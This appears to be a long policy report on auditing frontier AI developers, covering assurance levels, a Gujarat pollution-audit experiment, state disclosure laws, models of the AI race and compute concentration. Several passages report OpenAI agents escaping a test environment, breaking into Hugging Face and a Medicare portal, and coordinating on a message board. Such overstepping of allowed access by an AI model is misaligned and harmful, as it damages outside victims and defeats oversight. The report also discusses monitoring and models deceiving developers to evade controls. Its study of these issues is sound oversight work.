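An accurate test can still give a false picture of the company. A developer may have a well-behaved flagship product and a riskier research model that outside testers never see. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model of this kind. The test may also be out of date if the developer has since changed a filter or added a tool. Even if the public product is well protected, a thief may be able to steal the model from the company's servers, and the product's safeguards would then no longer matter.

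Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. A large undisclosed training run will show up in the company's chip use. Interviews can reveal whether staff really have the authority to stop a dangerous experiment.

### One claim, from start to finish

OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, after which they should pause the activity. An auditor could, for example, check whether staff follow this rule, which no test of Astra could show.

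The auditor would first have to make the claim precise by settling which alerts count as serious, when the 30 minutes start, and who may declare an alert false. It would then need access to the alert system, records of when each activity stopped, and the people on duty.

Next, the auditor might examine a random sample of 50 alerts. If staff mishandle one alert in ten, the chance that the sample contains no mishandled alerts is about 0.5 percent. If they mishandle one in a hundred, the chance is about 61 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting common mistakes than rare ones, and it can't detect mishandled alerts that the company has deleted. To check for deletions, the auditor can compare the alert log with records from other systems.

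The auditor then writes an opinion, which should say what it examined, what it left out and how confident it is. The company can correct factual errors before the opinion is final. If the company refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Under their proposal, the company's board gets the full report and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

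A bad audit opinion changes the developer's incentives only if someone acts on it. A regulator might impose a fine, an insurer might charge more, or a hospital might buy from another company. In the earlier formula for when skipping safety work benefits a developer, an audit raises p, the chance of getting caught, but does not by itself change R, the delay that follows.

An audit's value also depends on the standard the auditor applies. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. If the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its own policy, the developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

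### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs are rough guesses, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
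| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, the training data, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

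At AAL-1, the reader of an audit has to trust most of what the company says about itself. The auditor can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps in the company's documents, but can't tell whether staff follow those documents or whether the company has other, riskier models. According to the paper, METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude was among the first audits at this level. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch would probably have missed the agents' message board.

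An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests, confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use, and compares actual decisions with the written policy. These checks can expose negligence and cherry-picked results. Readers of the audit must still trust that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. An AAL-2 auditor at OpenAI in early July might have found the 27 June alert and the decision to let the evaluation continue. It might still have missed the importance of the message board, as OpenAI's own managers did.

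At AAL-3, auditors can look into anything and follow major decisions as the company makes them, so an auditor could have asked on 27 June why the evaluation was still running. The reader has to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A determined company with the skill to compromise the monitoring could still fool the auditors.

AAL-4 is meant for parties that expect each other to cheat, such as the United States and China if they agreed on safety standards. Several separate teams inspect the company, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Anyone relying on the audit has to assume little more than that the cryptography is sound and that nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think this level is infeasible today.

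"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't lying. That assumption is less safe in a race, because a developer that is falling behind has more to gain from hiding the safety work it skipped.

### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to please the company that hires it. Fixing the fee in advance doesn't remove this incentive, because the company can hire a different auditor next year. An AI evaluator also depends on the developer for access to the developer's next model.

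Auditors' dependence on fees from the companies they audit has been a problem in financial auditing for decades. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor's failures came to light, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, but those companies still pay their auditors. Professional rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the five American frontier developers, at equal fees, would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

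Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay for audits, including payment by insurers or business customers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. Insurers look promising because a lenient audit could cost them money. The paper doesn't choose between these options, partly because few people have tested them. One of the few tests took place in Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

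Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their pollution. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

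Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something different. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
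- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

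Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard, often with a reading just under the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

Pollution was also lower under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

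The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay achieves little if a plant can bribe an auditor whose work nobody checks, and re-checks are a weak deterrent if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same temptation, and judging by Gujarat's old rules, term limits and threats of losing a licence probably won't remove it. An AI regulator could copy Gujarat's main reforms by choosing the auditor, paying it from a levy on developers and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. Even the most demanding audits would cost a tiny fraction of a leading developer's revenue, so the expense would not be a serious obstacle.

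Re-checking is harder in AI. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. No such number exists for the safety of a frontier model, and METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. Two honest auditors could therefore easily disagree. Re-checks would work better for narrower facts, such as how much computing power a training run used, when staff responded to an alert, or whether a required test took place.

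Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. A regulator could still choose each developer's auditor without a lottery, and preventing the developer from dismissing its auditor may matter more than choosing the auditor at random.

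The biggest difference may be the regulator's power to act on a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so plant owners had good reason to fear an honest auditor. An honest auditor of an AI company might have much less effect if no authority had comparable powers.

### Audits in state law

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits by law. Under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the National Law Review. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. It checks whether the company substantially complies with the act and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted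 version, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The act also covers some activity before release. A developer's published safety framework must address the risks of internal use, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer violates it. An auditor could therefore ask about an internal evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

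However, the developer still hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The audits are also yearly, so a developer could release several models between them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after the first Astra. Brundage and colleagues think annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, but want new releases and serious incidents to trigger extra reviews.

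SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025 that did not become law that year, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a stronger defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have encouraged audits without requiring them, but it would also have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

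AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not have required any developer to undergo an audit. Brundage and colleagues want stronger oversight, by a body that could inspect auditors' work and take away their accreditation, similar to the one Congress created after the Enron scandal.

### The White House Accord and evaluators inside companies

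On 29 September 2026, all five American frontier developers and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

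Having all five companies in the accord is useful, because a developer that is the only one paying for serious audits may fall behind its rivals. The board committee could also make a company more likely to act on an auditor's warning. But the accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" may also let a company satisfy the third layer by having an outsider test a model without seeing the company's records.

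The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. They also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The new office could press companies to keep their promises, but the appointment doesn't make the accord enforceable.

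Earlier in September, Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An embedded evaluator could learn about a problem while there was still time to act. An evaluator working at OpenAI in late June might have heard about the alert while the agents were still running, whereas an annual auditor might have read about it months later.

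American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. Those examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas an AI company that invites an evaluator in can ask the evaluator to leave. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may also start to see things the company's way. Rotating evaluators would help, but few people are qualified to replace them.

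### Can audits slow a race?

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it lets each developer decide how much computing power to devote to capability research. In his model, audits can reduce risk only by increasing safety effort. He calculates what would happen if every developer had to use more of its computing power for safety research.

| Computing power for safety research | Share racing developers put into capability research | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
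|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, the largest increase in safety research cuts the risk in a race by about 21 percentage points, far less than a limit on speed would. Customer revenue, which the model leaves out, would probably restrain developers somewhat. But assuming that audits would increase safety research fivefold is optimistic, since the accord doesn't require any particular amount.

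Gan's conclusion fits the accord as written, because the companies made no promise about speed for an auditor to check, but it would be wrong as a general claim about audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-3 audit could find, for example, that a company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. If developers or a government set a speed limit, auditors could help enforce it.

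Audits could also make developers more willing to accept a common limit. When a single developer in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. A developer that expects its rivals to cheat therefore achieves little by keeping its own promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other back if each can see what the other is doing. An auditor could confirm that a rival was keeping to the limit without revealing how its models work.

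The stricter the limit on capability research, the better auditors need to be. Gan's common rule allows 0.06 percent of computing power for such research. His formulas imply that a developer that secretly added one percentage point would finish about 24 months ahead of its rivals and raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 75 percent. Auditors would have to find that 1 percent among the chips legitimately serving customers or doing safety research.

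Under Gan's gentler rule, which delays developers by at most a year, the limit is 7.7 percent. A developer that exceeded it by one percentage point would save less than a month and raise its chance of winning to only about 35 percent. A moderate limit would therefore be much easier to police, because a developer would have to hide a lot of computing power to gain much. But the risk of catastrophe under this rule is still 47 percent in the main scenario.

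AAL-3 auditors might be good enough for a moderate limit, since they should be able to find major hidden training runs, but only AAL-4 is designed to find small ones. Even a perfect count of chips would leave room for dispute about what the chips were used for, because some safety research also makes models more capable, and a developer could label its experiments to suit the rule. A limit on all research and development, which Hashim and colleagues mention, would avoid that dispute but also restrict safety research.

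Auditors at the two lower levels can't do this work reliably. Brundage and colleagues expect that these auditors will have to take a company's claims about its computing use largely on trust, so a developer that accepted a speed limit today would rely mostly on its rivals' own figures.

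## Disclosure rules and what rivals learn from them

A limit on the pace of development would work better if developers could trust one another's figures, and disclosure laws determine which figures developers must report and who sees them. When a developer publishes its safety practices, customers, journalists and prosecutors can check whether it follows them. Other companies can learn from incident reports that the same thing could happen to them. Rivals can use information about capabilities to judge how close the race is, and research findings help them catch up. Rivals can read anything made public, so legislators who want to inform only the government have to keep the reports confidential.

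### Knowing where rivals stand

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, teams are safest when nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. An ignorant team has to choose one safety level, s, without knowing whether it is ahead. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is enmity. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins one race in n. The gain and the loss balance when

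se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

When capabilities are unknown, average safety with two teams is half of μ/e. When every capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. The average lead is a third of μ, so average safety falls to a third of μ/e. It falls because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it will lose unless it cuts safety, while a team that doesn't know the capabilities knows that a small cut will rarely decide the race.

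The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with capabilities between 0 and 0.5:

| What teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

A disclosure law could not create the ignorance in the first row, because companies test their own models. A law that makes capabilities public moves developers from the second row to the third, which lowers the risk when enmity is 0.5 but does not change it when enmity is 1.

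Disclosure does raise the risk when capabilities vary more. If they range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the risk is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A strong team that can't see its rivals assumes it is probably ahead and stays careful, but if it sees a close rival, it has to take risks. This is a reason to be careful about publishing capabilities, but the paper's famous warning about too much information applies less to real companies than it first seems.

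Public information can also help developers reach agreements. Bova and colleagues find that companies often have more reason to join a profit-sharing pledge once they know one another's capabilities.

### Seeing a rival hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once, so they can't use what they learn to reward or punish a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can respond at any time. If each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a lag, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival will race in response, but the first firm keeps its lead.

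The more dangerous racing is, the longer the lag can be before firms can no longer hold back. In the earlier example, both firms race if the hazard is below 0.5, whatever they can see. Above 1.0, they can hold back however long the lag is. Between those limits, at the discount rate the paper uses in its illustrations, its formula gives a maximum lag of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 units, about seven times as long, at a hazard of 0.9. The units are abstract and don't convert into weeks.

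Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside the company could shorten the lag. But they assume that a model creates neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can be dangerous before then, which is another reason to disclose internal progress early.

A developer also needs rivals to notice when it stops. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even when they would certainly have stopped if they could observe each other without delay. The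 firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues during that time.

Learning sooner what a rival is doing mostly helps, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. This temptation matters when a firm suspects that its rival might never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can mean that firms lose so little by waiting that neither stops early, while much faster detection makes stopping early worthwhile again. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore do harm, although the paper derives this result only for a simplified case in which firms would prefer to stop together from the start.

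### Publishing the research itself

Gan considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. All developers would then work from the same frontier, so a faster developer would have no better chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also move everyone's frontier. With three developers, one company's extra research would account for a third of both the extra danger and the time saved. The company would therefore weigh the two in the same proportion as the industry as a whole, and the hazard externality would disappear.

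In Gan's main scenario, developers would then devote an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research, the same share as under a common rule. If the prize went to a random developer but findings stayed secret, they would devote 0.33 percent.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this. Developers publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Even a short delay matters, because in Gan's model a four-month head start over two equally matched rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 40 percent. Closed models have about that much of a lead over freely downloadable ones.

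Publishing findings would have the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model if it made all teams equally capable. The leader would lose its lead and its safety level would fall to zero, because a team could still win by cutting precautions. Gan's model rules this out by holding safety effort fixed and assuming that everyone arrives together. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest sharing discoveries, but to build trust and reduce enmity.

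These models reach different results largely because they make different information visible and give developers different ways to use it.

| Model | What rivals see | What they can do about it | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities | Choose a safety level once | Can raise or lower the risk |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Internal progress | Change speed at any time | Restraint becomes easier |
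| *Racing to Ruin* | That a rival has stopped | Stop for good | Usually helps, but can make firms wait for each other |
| Gan | Research findings | Use them immediately | Slows to the pace of a common rule |

The most useful disclosure for a legislator to require is probably whether a developer is keeping to a limit on development speed. Disclosing this supports restraint in models of the race where rivals can respond, and an auditor could confirm what the developer reports. No existing disclosure law requires it, because no law yet sets such a limit.

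### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties, in the statute's text as published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, differ in who gets the information:

| What a developer must disclose | When | Who gets it |
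|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
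| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | State emergency office, in confidence |

The framework must describe the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. A large developer has to follow its framework, but it sets the thresholds itself. If a rival gets ahead, the developer can weaken a safeguard as long as it publishes the change and its justification.

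The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, large developers are liable for false statements about whether they follow their framework. This gives a published promise more force than when only the company's reputation was at stake. But companies can choose which promises to put in that framework. Anthropic keeps the framework it wrote for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so dropping the pause pledge from that policy did not necessarily change what California law required of it.

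The reports on internal use cover the stage that outsiders can see least. The emergency office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents rivals from using the reports to check whether a developer is holding back, so the reports don't shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their value depends on what officials do with them, and the act gives those officials no power to stop a model.

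Employees may know things that no report mentions. An analysis for the California Legislature lists stronger whistleblower protection among the bill's main provisions. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update anyone who uses it.

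This makes it riskier for a company to skip a test in secret, because the people who would have run the test can report it. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the skipped test may have to rely on general employment law. The act also doesn't specifically protect anyone who goes to the press.

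### How New York's law differs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators passed that June would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. As a result, when it takes effect in January 2027, it will be mainly a disclosure law, like SB 53.

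New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Large developers will have to register with the office, which can write rules. In California, incident reports go to an emergency-management agency with many other responsibilities, so New York may be better placed to ask follow-up questions.

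The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labour law covers more workers than SB 53 does, but it does not require developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

### What developers have revealed so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The decline is partly due to changes in many of the criteria, which made the test harder. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A company that depends on selling frontier models has little commercial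 reason to disclose as much as IBM does.

Those scores predate SB 53, which took effect the following month, so they can't show whether developers comply with it. They also include subjects that the act mostly doesn't cover, such as where training data came from, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still get a low score.

A published framework gives outsiders something to compare a company's releases with. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the act, so the group could publicise its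 complaint but not take it to court.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and governments check those disclosures. The report argues that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

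The emergency office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised and combined information, so outsiders may learn how many incidents there were but not which company had them.

### The Medicare intrusion

Australia's experience shows how much depends on the definition of an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal that held data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government announced its plan for mandatory evaluations about five months later. A disclosure law would affect only the part of such a delay between the developer's discovery and its report to the authorities.

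SB 53 might not have required a report at all. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers the following:

- a theft of model weights, or a loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception

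An agent that reads health records without injuring anyone would fit only the last of these, and only if it had deceived OpenAI. New York's law has a similar definition but was not yet in force. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, but it is unclear whether that covers an intrusion in Australia.

Australian privacy law requires organisations to report breaches of personal data that are likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls on whoever holds the data, which here would be the government agency, and it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. A useful rule would therefore make the AI developer tell the victim even if nobody had been hurt, which SB 53 does not require.

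Reporting deadlines can also fall too late to warn the victim. If the Hugging Face break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents. New York's would have been about 23 July if its law had been in force. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in before either date.

If the reporting period had instead started on 27 June, when a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the misbehaving agents, California's deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. New York's would have been 30 June, ten days before the attack began. The start of the period therefore matters at least as much as its length. If it starts only once a developer understands what happened, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one with good monitoring. Legislators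 could fix this by starting the period when a competent developer should have known, or by requiring a short preliminary report after any serious alert.

Near misses need a different approach, because developers may stop investigating them if every report brings a penalty. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental rule violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar programme for AI could have encouraged OpenAI to report the escape from its test environment before anyone outside was harmed.

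### Boilerplate, security and copying

Critics worry that developers will respond to disclosure laws with long documents that commit them to very little. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, finds that SB 53 matches ten principles of AI governance only partially or vaguely, and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Making promises binding can worsen the problem, because a company that could be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to write a vague one. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about vague wording of this kind.

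Regulators can reduce the problem by asking developers for facts instead of intentions. A claim like "We monitor our agents carefully" is almost impossible to disprove, but if a developer had to report how many serious alerts it received and how quickly staff responded, auditors could check those numbers. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report them, so the objection is valid against the current law but not against disclosure in general.

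Disclosure could also help attackers get around a developer's defences. SB 53 lets companies remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go through a confidential channel, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, and are exempt from the state's public records law. These rules deal with most of the security risk, but they also let a company remove something merely embarrassing, and outsiders won't discover what was removed unless an official asks to see the original.

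The strength of the objection that disclosure helps rivals depends on what they learn. If they copy a better way of monitoring agents, the developer loses a small advantage and everyone else becomes safer. Test results published at release reveal less than companies might claim, because a competitor can open an account and test the model the same day. News of an unreleased model is more sensitive, because it could reassure rivals that a developer is holding back or convince them that they have to hurry. SB 53 avoids that danger by requiring developers to send information about internal use only to the state, but this gives developers no new reason to trust each other.

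## Who controls training compute and what merger law can reach

Some companies can learn about a rival's progress without any disclosure law, because they rent it computing power. Google, for instance, supplies chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Competition authorities in several countries have examined ties like this since 2023 and have mostly concluded that merger law doesn't cover them, because no company has taken over another.

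### From lithography machines to developers

Companies such as Nvidia design the chips that train AI models. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, print the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them to developers. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background paper for competition authorities, collects estimates of which companies lead at each step.

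| Step | Leading suppliers | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Over 80%, and the only maker of the type that the newest chips need |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 60% together |
| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Over 60% together |
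| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% together |

Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips, because a customer that switches to another brand may have to rewrite a lot of code. But Nvidia's share in the table covers only GPUs, so it leaves out the TPUs that Google designs for itself.

Google owns computing power equal to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of that. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

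Most of the companies racing to build frontier models own few of the chips they use. At the start of 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Until SpaceX bought xAI, it was the only large independent developer that owned most of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a rough estimate that these three developers together had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. Cloud companies have many other uses for their chips, including their own advertising systems, while a frontier developer can turn to only a handful of suppliers.

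The cloud companies have some power over Nvidia in turn. Its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and several of them design their own chips.

### Measuring concentration

Antitrust authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They take each company's market share in percent, square it, and add up the results:

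HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones.

The table uses Epoch's estimates to calculate roughly who owns AI computing power. Its total is the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
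| Google | 5 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% | 25 |
| Everyone else | 5.75 | 28.75% | 0 to 140 |
| Total | 20 | 100% | About 1,240 to 1,380 |

The last owners add almost nothing if there are thousands of them, and about 140 if each is nearly as big as Oracle.

In February 2025, the Trump administration's antitrust agencies decided to keep the 2023 US merger guidelines, which classify a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

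If Google bought Amazon, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 12.5 = 625, to between about 1,865 and 2,005, and the merged company would own 37.5 percent of the computing power. The merger would fail both tests. Under the previous guidelines, from 2010, a market was highly concentrated only above 2,500, so the same merger would have met less resistance.

If Google bought Anthropic instead, this index would hardly change, because Anthropic owns so few chips. But the deal would remove one of the main frontier developers, and an authority would have to measure the market for AI models to see that effect. The ordinary index doesn't reflect Google's and Amazon's existing minority stakes in Anthropic in either market, because it treats two companies as either completely separate or a single company.

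The choice of market changes the answer in other ways too. The table includes Meta, but developers can't rent from it because it has no cloud business and uses its chips mostly for itself. Among sellers of GPUs, Nvidia's share alone would put the index above 6,400.

### Influence without a takeover

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It later became OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and got an exclusive licence to its technology. An exclusive supplier has influence even without shares, because a developer that needs more chips for its next model can't get them from anyone else.

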